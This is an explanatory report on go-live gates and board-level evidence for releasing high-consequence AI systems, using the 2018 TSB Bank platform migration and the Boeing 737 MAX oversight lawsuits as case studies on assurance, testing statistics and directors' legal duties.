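# Go-live gates and board-level evidence for releasing high-consequence AI systems

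## What a go-live gate is and what counts as evidence

A go-live gate is a decision point that an AI system cannot pass into use until it meets stated conditions and a named person or body approves. It establishes who can refuse to release the system, and on what evidence. Developers reach this point when they publish a model, or earlier, when their own staff start to use it (internal deployment). Buyers reach it when they start using a supplier's product with patients, benefit claimants or bank customers. The stakes are greatest for high-consequence systems, meaning those whose failure could cause death, serious injury, loss of rights or livelihood, or large-scale damage.

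Project managers used gates long before AI developers did. *Assurance levels that work together improve project delivery outcomes*, a UK government guide for civil servants, describes gates as points at which decision-makers consider whether to proceed, pause, change or stop. British departments hold one of their gate reviews just before a new service opens. The *Gate 4 Review* workbook from the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA) lists what reviewers should find: test results that meet criteria set in advance, a tested fallback plan in case the launch goes wrong, named people who make the go or no-go decision and, if problems remain, a comparison of the risks of launching and of waiting.

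### The parts of a gate

A go-live gate that can stop a release has seven parts: the event that triggers it, its conditions, the evidence, the decision right, the means of enforcement, a rule for waivers, and the date approval expires.

Launch is the obvious trigger for a go-live gate, but an AI service can also change without a launch. *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model from the British government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), lists five kinds of change that call for fresh checks: an edited prompt or configuration, retraining, a new version, a change of model by the supplier, and an update to the documents the system draws on for its answers. In the highest of its four risk tiers, if the supplier changes the model, the service stops until the department has validated it again.

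Conditions are the results a system must show, and somebody has to set them before the results come in. CDDO sets default thresholds for each tier. A service in the top tier, which covers decisions with legal or safety consequences, must get at least 95% of held-out test cases right, with an accuracy gap between protected groups of no more than 3 percentage points. It may make unsupported claims on at most 1% of representative prompts, and must correctly refuse at least 98% of unsafe or out-of-scope requests. These thresholds are debatable, since an error rate of 5% is a lot when the decision concerns someone's legal rights, but setting them in advance means a team that misses them cannot argue afterwards that it passed.

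Decision-makers receive an evidence pack, a fixed set of test results, known failures, dissenting views and open risks. Because the set is fixed, the team cannot choose which results to send. CDDO also scores teams' answers to assessors from 1 to 4. "We have tested this" scores 1, labelled "Assertion only". To score 4, a team must connect a test result to a control, name the control's owner and explain what would make the team revise the arrangement.

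The decision right is the recognized authority to approve, refuse, delay or stop a release. Even an organization's written rules can leave it unclear who holds this right, as CDDO's model does. Under the model's description of governance, a departmental Assurance Board approves go-live. But its table of responsibilities makes the senior responsible owner, the official who answers for the project, accountable for the go-live decision and lists the Assurance Board among those the owner consults. If the owner wants to launch and the board objects, the service can go live under the table of responsibilities but not under the description of governance.

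Enforcement is whatever stops a system from going live after its release has been refused. It can be technical, such as release credentials that the development team does not hold, or it can be a contract or a legal rule. Under a US federal security control, reproduced in ATO Pathways' *CA-6*, a senior official authorizes a system's operation and explicitly accepts the risk to the organization, to individuals and to the nation. A review without enforcement is not a gate. In NISTA's *Undertaking Project and Programme Assurance Reviews* (2026), a briefing note for reviewers, the review team rates a project red, amber or green, and the project team cannot negotiate the rating. A red rating carries a recommendation not to proceed, and the department's accounting officer and the Treasury are told of it, but the reviewers have no authority to stop the project.

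A waiver is a recorded decision, with an owner, reasons and an end date, to launch a system that has missed a condition. Sooner or later somebody will have a good reason to ask for one. NISTA's amber rating similarly lets a project go ahead, but the project has to report back on each condition by a set time. It also matters who can grant the waiver. Under CDDO's model, a department may tighten the accuracy floors by itself but needs a higher board's consent to loosen them, which keeps the power to waive away from the people with a launch date to meet.

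Approval also has to end. Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI* describes how a system can keep its approval, documentation and place on the risk register while its use changes. For example, staff may begin to defer to software that should only support their decisions, or a company may start ranking documents with a model it adopted to summarize them. Erpenbach recommends that boards treat material updates, changes of provider and new integrations as events that may reopen approval. Because some changes go unnoticed, approval also needs an expiry date that forces a review. CDDO asks for quarterly re-certification in the top tier.

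### Who does what

The development team builds the system, runs most of the tests and compiles the evidence pack. It knows the system best, but it also wants the release, so it should not judge whether the evidence is sufficient. Competent, independent reviewers who do not answer to the team should make that judgment, and their objections must be resolved before launch. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend that some of these reviewers come from outside the company and have the explicit goal of finding flaws, since developers have blind spots about their own systems.

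Executives weigh the evidence against the consequences of delay, approve or refuse the release, and answer for the result. The board decides how much risk the organization will bear, which releases executives may approve alone, and who may grant waivers. It must also find out whether the gate works. It cannot delegate all of this to a committee. HM Treasury's *ARAC Handbook*, guidance for audit and risk committees in British government, leaves scrutiny of key risks with the board and gives the committee a supporting role.

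Some boards will want to make the release decision themselves. This is defensible for a handful of high-consequence releases, because directors are under less pressure to meet the launch date than anyone else in the organization. But a board that has approved a release will find it awkward to judge the executives who recommended it, and directors who meet a few times a year cannot decide on every model update. Leaving approval with an executive and giving the board the power to halt a release avoids most of these problems, provided the board learns enough to know when to use that power.

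*Assurance*, from the British consultancy the Good Governance Institute, offers boards a useful rule for reading reports that mark each item red, amber or green: managers should attend to the reds, and those who govern should attend to the greens. Somebody is already working on the reds, but nobody is working on a problem wrongly marked green. *Constructive challenge*, from NHS Providers, the body that represents England's hospital trusts, suggests testing a green by comparing what executives report with what directors see in the organization and what staff and users tell them.

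### Assurance and reassurance

Health-service boards use the words "reassurance" and "assurance" for what they may find behind a green rating. In the Good Governance Institute's *Governance 101* (2021), a board member asks whether the hospital is keeping an accurate record of deaths. The answer "yes, we are" is reassurance on its own, and assurance if it comes with six months of the documents that went to the hospital's mortality group.

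The health service learned this distinction through hard experience. In 2009 the Audit Commission, then a public auditor, examined 15 hospital trusts and found their board members "too trusting" (Klaushofer, 2009, *NHS boards 'fail to scrutinise information'*). In the worst cases assurance had turned into a "paper chase". One trust could not produce a copy of its own strategic objectives, according to the trade journal HSJ. Respondents to a 2024 governance survey by NHS Providers still complained that they often got more reassurance than assurance. In September 2026 the Thirlwall Inquiry into events at the Countess of Chester Hospital criticized a process under which the board "did not routinely receive information about neonatal deaths", as quoted in Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report*. Outside the health service, the board of TSB, a British bank, likewise approved a software migration in 2018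 based on confirmations of readiness.

The UK government similarly defines assurance as confidence that comes from objective information and not from opinion alone. Objectivity is not enough, though. The six months of committee papers in the Institute's hospital example are weaker evidence than they look, because a hospital with inaccurate death records would have them too. Checking a sample of actual deaths against the register would be better evidence, because the result would depend on whether the records were accurate.

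Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) argue in *Assurance 2.0* that evidence in general has to distinguish a claim from its negation. On that view, assurance is confidence based on evidence that would probably have looked different if the system were not ready, while reassurance is a statement of readiness that somebody would probably have made anyway.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts numbers on the difference. Suppose a board starts from an 80% chance that a system is ready, and management sends a readiness report. Teams with a deadline nearly always produce one: say 95% of the time when the system is ready and 90% of the time when it is not. Then

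P(ready | report) = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.76 / 0.94 ≈ 81%.

The report has moved the board by one percentage point. Now take a test that a ready system passes 90% of the time and an unready one 10% of the time:

P(ready | pass) = (0.80 × 0.90) / (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10) = 0.72 / 0.74 ≈ 97%.

The same figures, counted over 100 such systems, also give the cases in which the news is bad:

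| What the board learns | Ready systems (80) | Unready systems (20) | Chance that the system is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report arrives | 76 | 18 | 81% |
| No report arrives | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| System passes the test | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| System fails the test | 8 | 18 | 31% |

Only the failed test would give most boards a reason to refuse. The result depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is about 1.06 for the report and 9 for the test. The statistician I. J. Good used the logarithm of this ratio to measure the weight of evidence. By that measure, it would take 41 independent readiness reports to outweigh the one test.

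The test's advantage shrinks if the team may retry it and report only the pass. With three independent attempts, an unready system passes 27% of the time, and the board's 97% falls to 94%. With ten, it falls to 86%. An evidence pack should therefore record how many times the team ran the test as well as the result.

Board members are unlikely to know these percentages, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against assigning them. They think a rough "low", "medium" or "high" is enough. They give the example of a test oracle, the means by which testers judge whether an output is correct. Developers offer as evidence that they validated the oracle thoroughly on the previous version of the system. A critic then asks whether the requirements have changed since, and the answer is "yes, a little". Without further information about what changed, the evidence is as likely with a bad oracle as with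 a good one, so it has no weight. Directors can ask, without any arithmetic, whether they would have received the same paper even if its claim were false.

### What a run without failures supports

Dangerous failures are often rare, and a test report may well list none. How much that supports depends on the number of trials. Let each trial fail with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials produce no failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, set this chance at 5%:

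(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. By this "rule of three", zero failures in n trials supports, at 95% confidence, a failure rate no higher than about 3/n. The 95% means that a system with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such n-trial tests, not that this particular system has a 95% probability of being at or below that limit.

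In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to apply the rule to series of more than 30 patients, so that they would not mistake a complication rate of zero for safety. They took the rule from a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

To support CDDO's 1% ceiling on unsupported claims, a tester needs 300 answers from the AI system with no failures. One failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so the tester then needs about 475 trials. A 1% failure rate still means 1,000 failures a day in a service that handles 100,000 cases a day. Showing that the rate is no more than one in 100,000 takes 300,000 trials with no failures.

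All of this holds only under assumptions that AI tests often break. The trials must be independent, and 300 rewordings of ten questions are closer to ten trials than to 300. They must represent real use, including users who try to make the system misbehave. The tested version must be the one that goes live. The grader must catch every failure, because a grader that misses half of them doubles the bound to 6/n. The team must also count every run, including those with unfavorable results.

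*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that the 3/n rule ignores what people already know, and that a deliberately cautious bound can mislead when used in a later calculation. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that combining several of these bounds compounds their pessimism. Both are good reasons not to build a whole risk model out of 3/n, but the rule still works as a quick check on a slide that reports "no failures".

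A release usually depends on many claims. Developers can assemble these in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Barrett and colleagues worked through part of one, a seven-component argument that a model could not give serious help to cyberattackers. For 95% confidence in the whole argument, they needed about 99.3% in each component (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). With 95% in each, confidence in the whole would be only about 70%. These figures assume that the components are independent and must all hold, and an argument with several different lines of support for the same claim could give higher confidence. They still doubt that anyone can reach 99.3% where a component depends on a judgment about the future. Car electronics and aircraft software have standards that fix how much assurance a given level of risk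 requires. Barrett and colleagues knew of none for frontier AI, so each developer has to decide how much is enough, preferably before anyone has seen the results.

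## TSB Bank, 2018: a board approves a go-live on confirmations

In April 2018 TSB, a British retail bank with 5.2 million customers, moved to a new banking platform over one weekend and left many of them unable to use their accounts. The platform was not an AI system, but few go-live decisions by a board are as well documented. The law firm Slaughter and May investigated at the board's request and reported in November 2019. Two regulators fined the bank in 2022, and the *Final Notice* (2022) from one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, reconstructs the decision almost meeting by meeting.

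### The date came before the plan

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computers under a contract that could run until 2024. To leave early, it could have the Lloyds platform copied or migrate to a different one. Its advisers recommended the copy, and the board agreed. Then the Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB. Sabadell had already moved seven banks onto its own platform, Proteo, and expected to save about £160 million a year by moving TSB as well. It wanted to finish the move by the end of 2017. In December 2015 TSB's board made Proteo its preferred option and kept the copy as a fallback.

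TSB needed a British version of Proteo, which still had to be built. SABIS, Sabadell's IT subsidiary, would build it, transfer the data and then run the service with the help of 85 subcontractors. SABIS had no experience of managing large numbers of British subcontractors. The board was told in a memo that it was "key" to ensure that TSB, Sabadell and Lloyds were together capable of the migration, but the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) found that the directors did not discuss how to assess this.

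Managers worked backwards from the deadline to set a go-live date of 5 November 2017. They called the plan "aspirational" and meant to check it against detailed requirements later. By May 2017, user acceptance testing, in which a bank's own staff check that each function works, was months late. In July the PRA warned TSB that the backlog could put it under pressure to "cut corners". In September, almost a month before the board had a new plan to approve, the bank dropped the November date and announced that it would go live in the first quarter of 2018.

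That plan relied on repairing defects faster. In September, consultants had calculated that at the current rate TSB would need another 23 weeks, until the end of February 2018, to pass even a reduced set of 38,848 acceptance tests. The new plan started later and contained slightly more tests, 39,278, but scheduled nearly all of them to finish by the end of December. Risk Oversight, the bank's independent risk function, called the assumptions reasonable but noted that it had had no time to check them in detail. Internal Audit had not tested whether SABIS had the capacity. The board approved the plan in October, and the testing ended in April.

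The plan also contained 15 principles meant to keep the migration safe, and by January 2018 TSB had accepted that it would depart from three of them. It had promised to run fewer phases of work at once, to complete a clean trial of the data transfer before starting dress rehearsals, and to set aside time for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after the code has changed). Keeping these promises would have taken more time. In February, Sabadell told investors that the migration would take place on 21 April. The PRA accepts that TSB always intended to wait until it was ready, but each public date made waiting harder.

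### Giving up the fallback

TSB moved a few services early, including cash machines and the mobile app, and moved nearly everything else in one weekend. A staged move between platforms run by different companies would have been harder and more costly, TSB believed Lloyds would resist it, and customers with several products might have had them split between two systems. But moving in one weekend meant TSB could not go back to Lloyds's platform if the new one failed. IBM told Computer Weekly that it had been more cautious on a similar project, running several trial migrations, reversing them and fixing the faults, then opening the platform to staff and selected groups of customers before the full launch.

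The minutes of the board's December 2015 meeting record that it must not give up the option of a copy and then find the migration unworkable. On 10 April 2018 the board agreed to serve notice on Lloyds, which ended that option. No executive had yet signed off their department as ready. The directors wanted an overall judgment on whether the bank had tested enough, and management promised it for 18 April, the day of the go-live decision. TSB could still have postponed the go-live weekend, since it had a back-up date in May, but it had given up its long-term alternative eight days before the evidence was due. A gate has to come before the first step that an organization cannot undo, which in this case was serving notice on Lloyds.

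### What the board received

The main paper for 18 April was 972 pages long. It was based on what TSB called the Assurance Matrix, a grid of five parts of the program against four performance standards. Each cell had a set of questions, and the supporting documents were in a virtual data room. Executives answered the questions for their own departments and then signed attestations of readiness. The attestations were identical, except that the one from the chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had an extra paragraph about SABIS.

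When the board met, eight of the twelve attestations were complete, and eight functions that TSB had classed as "must-have" still had to pass a test or get a workaround. The directors discussed these and a warning from the PRA five days earlier that there might not be time for adequate testing. They were satisfied with the answers and set up a sub-committee, which gave its approval the next day, after the remaining attestations had arrived.

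The board got its information about SABIS indirectly. On 4 April SABIS asked its four most critical subcontractors to confirm that they were ready, and three replied within a day. On 5 April SABIS wrote to TSB that it had these confirmations, that it expected the fourth, and that it felt "comfortable" that the remaining tests would reveal no cause for concern. The fourth arrived on 10 April. All but one of these statements, counting SABIS's own, listed unfinished tasks or tests. TSB had not received the subcontractors' confirmations, and the board papers did not include SABIS's letter. The directors got Abarca's paragraph, which left out the caveats and stated that SABIS "will have performed" its obligations and that he was satisfied they could rely on its confirmation.

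All this was reassurance. The supplier was very unlikely to refuse when its customer, which was also its sister company, asked for "comfort" two weeks before launch.

### The test in one data center

The new platform ran in two data centers in an "active-active" arrangement, meaning that both were to serve customers at once and either could serve everyone if the other failed. A load balancer would divide the traffic between them. TSB planned to test this arrangement under a heavy simulated load, but it had no separate test environment, so it had to use the live platform, where some services were already running. According to Tech Monitor, Slaughter and May concluded that the need to protect those services limited what TSB could test.

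A full test would have put the cash machines out of action for three or four hours. TSB's testing forum discussed this on 28 February 2018, and the bank initially decided to test both centers anyway. SABIS then proposed testing only one, and TSB accepted, outside the forum and without a written record. Its IT staff reasoned that if half the capacity could carry the load, full capacity could carry it easily.

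That reasoning holds only if lack of capacity is the one thing that can go wrong. After launch, configuration errors emerged in the load balancer and the component that checked logins. When a customer logged in at one center, the next request sometimes went to the other, which had no session for that customer, so the customer saw a message that the session had expired. A test in one center could not reproduce this fault because there was no second center for the request to go to. The system would have passed whether or not the two centers worked together, so the pass was no evidence that they did (a likelihood ratio of 1).

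Opinions differ on how much the full test would have revealed. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) concludes that the test would probably have exposed the fault. The Prudential Regulation Authority said only that TSB lost an opportunity to find some of the problems. TSB accepted that the test might have found them, according to BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. Even a moderate chance of finding the problems would have justified a few hours without cash machines.

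The 65-page final test report came out on the afternoon before the board met. It disclosed that the tests had used "half the installed capacity", but presented this as a reason to expect better performance in real use. At 17:19 that day, executives received a two-page summary that did not flag the missing test, and they relied on it for their attestations. Until February, the plan was for each executive to vouch for the performance tests that mattered to their own department. TSB then gave that job to the IT function, apparently without pointing out the change to the board, so the department responsible for the tests also interpreted the results for everyone else.

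Set beside the evidence that the Prudential Regulation Authority found behind them, the other confirmations look little better:

| Confirmation | Evidence behind it on 18 April |
|---|---|
| SABIS: the platform will be ready, and the last tests will give no cause for concern | Tests ended on 17 April, but the load test of online and mobile banking had covered only one data center |
| Critical subcontractors: our infrastructure can handle the expected volumes | Confirmations dated from 4 to 10 April, most with work outstanding; TSB asked for no update |
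| Chief information officer: SABIS is prepared | No formal assessment of whether SABIS could run the platform; services already live had suffered incidents and slow recoveries |
| Department heads: our performance requirements are met | A two-page summary from the IT function |
| Management: the platform has had enough testing | Acceptance tests ran into April; no clean trial of the data transfer and no separate regression phase |
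| Risk Oversight: the bank can proceed | "Limited coverage" of performance, regression and live testing |

Risk Oversight had also stopped work early. Executives asked it to finish by 8 April because its reviews were taking people away from launch preparations and might raise new problems too late to solve. Internal Audit looked at the final performance results but not the underlying data.

### The cost

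The platform went live on the evening of Sunday 22 April. On the Monday, customers tried to log in about 900,000 times. The Financial Conduct Authority found that only about 10% of internet banking logins succeeded, and that 59% of the payments customers attempted through internet banking failed. People who telephoned waited about 90 minutes, and 70% gave up. Others went to their branch, where the software was also crashing. Before TSB took the service down for repairs, about 440 customers could see online the account details of someone closely linked to them.

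Up to 1.9 million people could not bank online, some for several weeks. TSB did not return to normal until 10 December. It received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress in the first year. Lunn (2019), in *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown*, put the total cost at £330 million, including fraud losses. The Financial Conduct Authority fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, a total of £48.65 million. Without a 30% discount for settling, the fines would have been £69.5 million, according to the Bank of England.

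The data itself arrived intact. TSB had rehearsed the transfer repeatedly, at full scale and against the clock, and the transfer worked.

### The penalty on the chief information officer

Since 2016 British banks have had to name the senior managers who are responsible for each part of the business. Abarca was responsible for IT and the relationship with SABIS. Under Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 he had to take reasonable steps to ensure that his part of the bank complied with regulation, including the rules on supervising outsourced services. The Prudential Regulation Authority concluded in its *Final Notice* (2023) that he broke that rule. It set his fine at £116,600, 15% of his annual income, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled.

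The PRA held him liable for not doing enough to find out whether SABIS was right, not simply because the platform failed or SABIS turned out to be wrong. SABIS's letter partly described what it expected to happen, and he knew that some tests were unfinished when SABIS wrote it. He did not ask for an updated letter in the thirteen days before the board met. He also did not check whether SABIS had questioned its subcontractors' statements before passing them on. He had reason to doubt SABIS because services already running on the platform had broken down and recovered slowly, and as late as February SABIS had not finished its system for managing suppliers. SABIS had asked TSB to lend it an experienced person to get the basics done in time.

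The subcontractors' contracts met the PRA's outsourcing rules, and SABIS belonged to the same group as TSB, but neither fact was a defense. A contract only establishes what a supplier has promised. The law firm Freshfields took the notice to imply that Abarca should have investigated further and challenged SABIS.

The PRA did not find him dishonest or reckless, and it credited him with a leading part in postponing the original launch. The case is more instructive for other executives because he had shown he would delay a launch, yet still fell short by passing on a supplier's assurances. He was also an awkward person to judge SABIS, because he had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company until he joined TSB in October 2015. The PRA did not list this as a failing, but a board that wanted independent challenge would have looked for a second opinion.

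### TSB's objections

Slaughter and May concluded that the platform was not ready for all of TSB's customers and that SABIS was not ready to run it. In a passage quoted by QA Financial, the firm criticized the board for not putting "certain additional common sense challenges" to executives. The board published the report but rejected parts of it. TSB (2019) argued that a key cause was the inconsistent configuration of two data centers that were supposed to be identical, and that nothing the directors saw had suggested trouble on this scale. TSB said they had relied on "a significant volume of objective evidence": attestations, written and oral assurances from suppliers, nine successful rehearsals and early launches, and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. Outside experts had also assessed the governance as rigorous.

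The rehearsals were good evidence about the data transfer, and the pilot could show whether individual functions worked. But the pilot was too small to show what would happen when millions of customers arrived together, and the signatories of the attestations mostly repeated what somebody else had told them. TSB failed to discover the configuration error that caused the platform to fail because it had assumed that the data centers matched and never obtained the complete design documents that would have let it check.

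Paul Pester, TSB's chief executive at the time, had a stronger defense. He replied that, if the findings were right, SABIS had "rolled the dice" by testing only one data center without his or the board's knowledge (Scottish Financial Review, *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report*, 2019). The PRA's account partly supports him, because nobody escalated the decision. But TSB's own IT function had agreed to it, and the fact was in the test report the day before the vote. Even directors who have not heard of such a decision can ask how a test differed from real use.

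### Questions that would have exposed the gap

These questions require no knowledge of load balancers, and somebody at TSB or SABIS could have answered each one at the time, although good questions are easy to devise after a failure.

- In October 2017: at the current rate, when will acceptance testing finish? The consultants had already worked out that it would be the end of February at the earliest, two months later than the plan.
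- On 10 April: why are we giving up our fallback before we have the test results?
- On 18 April: may we read SABIS's letter and the subcontractors' confirmations, and which sentences describe finished work? The directors would have found forecasts and lists of outstanding tasks.
- What has Risk Oversight not examined, and who asked it to stop? Its opinion acknowledged gaps in the performance and regression testing, and the executives seeking approval had asked it to stop.
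- Has SABIS rehearsed a serious failure with us? TSB had told the board in 2017 that SABIS would join the final crisis exercise. The exercise took place in March 2018 without SABIS, and on the assumption that any failure would last a few days.
- How did the performance test differ from what customers will use on Monday? It used one data center instead of two.
- If the two centers did not work together, would the system have failed that test? It would not.

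## Boeing 737 MAX: what a board must be told and what the law requires

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people. Lion Air Flight 610 went into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. On both flights, an automated flight-control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), repeatedly forced the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. TSB's directors had 972 pages in front of them when they voted, whereas Boeing's shareholders alleged that their directors received no regular safety reports at all. Their lawsuit tested how little directors may know about safety before they breach their legal duties.

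The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted higher and farther forward, and they tended to lift the nose in some steep maneuvers. MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It activated when readings showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any flight, so a single false reading could trigger it. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control column, but it started again seconds later if the reading stayed high. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew could not have looked it up.

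### What reached the directors

Boeing is incorporated in Delaware, like most large American companies, so the shareholders sued in that state's business court, the Court of Chancery. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) decided only whether the suit could go ahead. At that stage the judge, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, had to accept the shareholders' factual allegations and draw reasonable inferences in their favor. The directors denied wrongdoing, and the case settled before trial.

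According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for airplane safety. The Audit Committee dealt with risk, but mainly financial risk. Safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda, and no protocol required management to report on it. Directors heard about the MAX through occasional management reports, most of which were favorable or about business strategy. Vice Chancellor Zurn inferred that managers had seen warning signs about the aircraft and that none of them reached the board.

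Boeing had management-level safety reviews, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft. Neither fact defeated the claim, because the case depended on what the directors themselves had set up. Engineers can run a thorough safety process without the board being informed.

The board was also slow to respond to the first crash. The directors held their first call about it on 23 November, 25 days later, and attendance was optional. They first discussed it formally at their regular December meeting. In February 2019 they decided to postpone any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished. In the 2021 opinion, Zurn described the board as accepting management's view of the aircraft and treating the crash as a publicity and litigation matter.

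After the second crash, David Calhoun, then the lead independent director, told reporters that the board had met very quickly after the first one and had considered grounding the fleet, but the records suggested otherwise. Zurn thought such statements supported an inference that the directors knew their response had fallen short. The directors objected in their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that she had only a partial record, without the complete transcripts of Calhoun's remarks.

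Even the shareholders' lawyer, Joel Friedlander, thought it would be very difficult to hold any director liable for the first crash. He thought the claim about the months between the crashes was stronger. Keeping the fleet in the air after October 2018 was in effect a second release decision, and there was new evidence from the first crash. A stop condition could have put that decision before the directors within days. For example, it could have required them to meet after any fatal accident in which an automated system may have played a part.

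### The settlement

Zurn approved a settlement in February 2022 at a hearing in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2022). The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to Boeing, because shareholders had sued on the company's behalf. It was the largest recovery on an oversight claim in Delaware, but about 1% of the more than $20 billion in harm that Boeing attributed to the grounding. The directors paid nothing personally and admitted nothing, and Zurn noted that they had "not been held liable".

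Boeing also accepted changes to its governance, binding for at least four years and in the case of the ombudsperson for five. It agreed to:

- add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and keep at least three such directors on the board;
- separate the posts of chief executive and chair;
- appoint only independent directors to the Aerospace Safety Committee, which the board had set up after the second crash;
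- have the chief aerospace safety officer report to the full board at least twice a year;
- inform the committee of safety concerns from employees, FAA airworthiness directives, the issue of FAA certificates and significant communications with the FAA;
- create an ombudsperson program;
- keep considering safety measures when it set executives' pay, and publish the safety improvements it had made since the crashes.

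The list of matters that must go to the committee is the easiest part for other organizations to copy. It limits management's discretion over what the directors hear. An AI developer could require that its board be told about every formal safety objection from staff, every warning from a regulator and every serious incident.

One shareholder wanted a certified pilot on the board, and two objectors wanted the directors to pay or to express remorse. Zurn replied that a trial could not have produced the reforms, though it might have led to a finding of liability.

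### The duty of oversight

The duty goes back to a 1996 Court of Chancery decision about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over unlawful payments to doctors. Shareholders sued its directors for failing to notice. In approving a settlement, the court reasoned that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate system for reporting information to them. It said that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show a lack of good faith.

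The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in 2006, in *Stone v. Ritter*. To hold directors liable, shareholders must show either that the directors utterly failed to put any reporting system in place, or that they had one and consciously failed to monitor it, typically by ignoring red flags. Both failures breach the duty of loyalty. Delaware companies may protect their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most do, but they cannot protect them from liability for disloyalty.

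For years courts rarely let such claims proceed, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court allowed one to survive a motion to dismiss. Blue Bell, a large American ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. It recalled all its products, closed every plant and laid off more than a third of its workforce. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. The court held that a company that makes only ice cream depends on the safety of its food, and that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor a risk so "mission critical". It was not enough that managers followed food regulations. Two years later, Zurn applied the same reasoning to airplane safety at Boeing and found that the shareholders had stated claims by both routes.

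The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) extended the duty to officers, the executives who run a company day to day, because directors depend on them for timely information. According to the law firm Goodwin (2023), it was the first Delaware decision to do so expressly. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the global head of human resources, had consciously ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that the judge let the claim against him proceed in January but dismissed the lawsuit in March.

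An officer's duty of oversight generally covers the officer's own area of the business. A head of safety testing who deliberately kept failed results from the board would be an obvious target for an oversight claim. But Delaware law is much more lenient than the British rule under which the regulator fined TSB's chief information officer. An oversight claim on the same facts would probably fail in Delaware, because the regulator did not find him dishonest or reckless.

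A board can satisfy its Caremark duty by setting up a serious reporting system and paying attention to the reports, even if the directors then approve the release of a system that fails. Caremark does not require directors to make release decisions at all, so a committee's power to refuse a release has to come from another source, such as the contractual approval right at OpenAI.

### Why claims usually fail

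Boeing's board soon faced the same court over another accident. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries. Boeing staff had removed four bolts to repair defective rivets and had not put the bolts back. They had also not recorded the removal or carried out a quality inspection. Shareholders sued 25 current and former directors and officers in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, which Zurn (2026) dismissed in August 2026.

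The case failed on a procedural requirement that many other cases also fail to meet. A claim for harm to a company belongs to the company, so its board normally decides whether to sue. Shareholders may bypass the board only if they set out particular facts showing that the directors could not decide impartially, for instance because most of them face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. The shareholders therefore have to make a detailed case against the directors before they can question any witnesses.

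They also have to show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Gross negligence will not do, and an honest attempt to solve a problem usually defeats the claim even if the attempt fails. Boeing's records from 2022 onward showed a board that was at least trying:

| | Before the crashes, as alleged in the first suit | 2022 to 2024, from company records in the second |
|---|---|---|
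| Committee responsible for airplane safety | None | Aerospace Safety Committee, with at least 23 meetings from January 2022 to July 2024 |
| Safety at board meetings | No regular discussion | Discussed at every meeting |
| Reports from management | Occasional and mostly favorable | Regular reports on supplier defects, repairs, debris left in aircraft, tools and record-keeping |
| Serious incidents | No protocol for telling the board | Reports intended to reach directors within 24 hours or as soon as practicable |
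| Result | Claim against the directors went ahead and settled | Claim dismissed |

The shareholders recited these reports over 95 pages of their complaint and argued that nearly every one was a red flag. Zurn disagreed for several reasons. Many reports described business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce, and gave no sign that Boeing was breaking the law. Others mentioned FAA enforcement letters without showing that the directors knew what the letters were about. The shareholders also didn't show that the reports on debris and unapproved parts were connected to the missing bolts. A red flag has to point to misconduct similar to what caused the harm and make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies bad faith.

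Zurn's treatment of one recurring problem shows how much the law tolerates. Boeing employees sometimes stamped manufacturing steps as properly completed when they were not. In 2022 management told directors about root-cause analysis, new mandatory training and simpler instructions. The 2023 report found that the rate of incorrect stamps had stayed steady since 2021 and the efforts had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn saw this as a continuing risk that management was addressing, so she did not infer that the directors had acted in bad faith.

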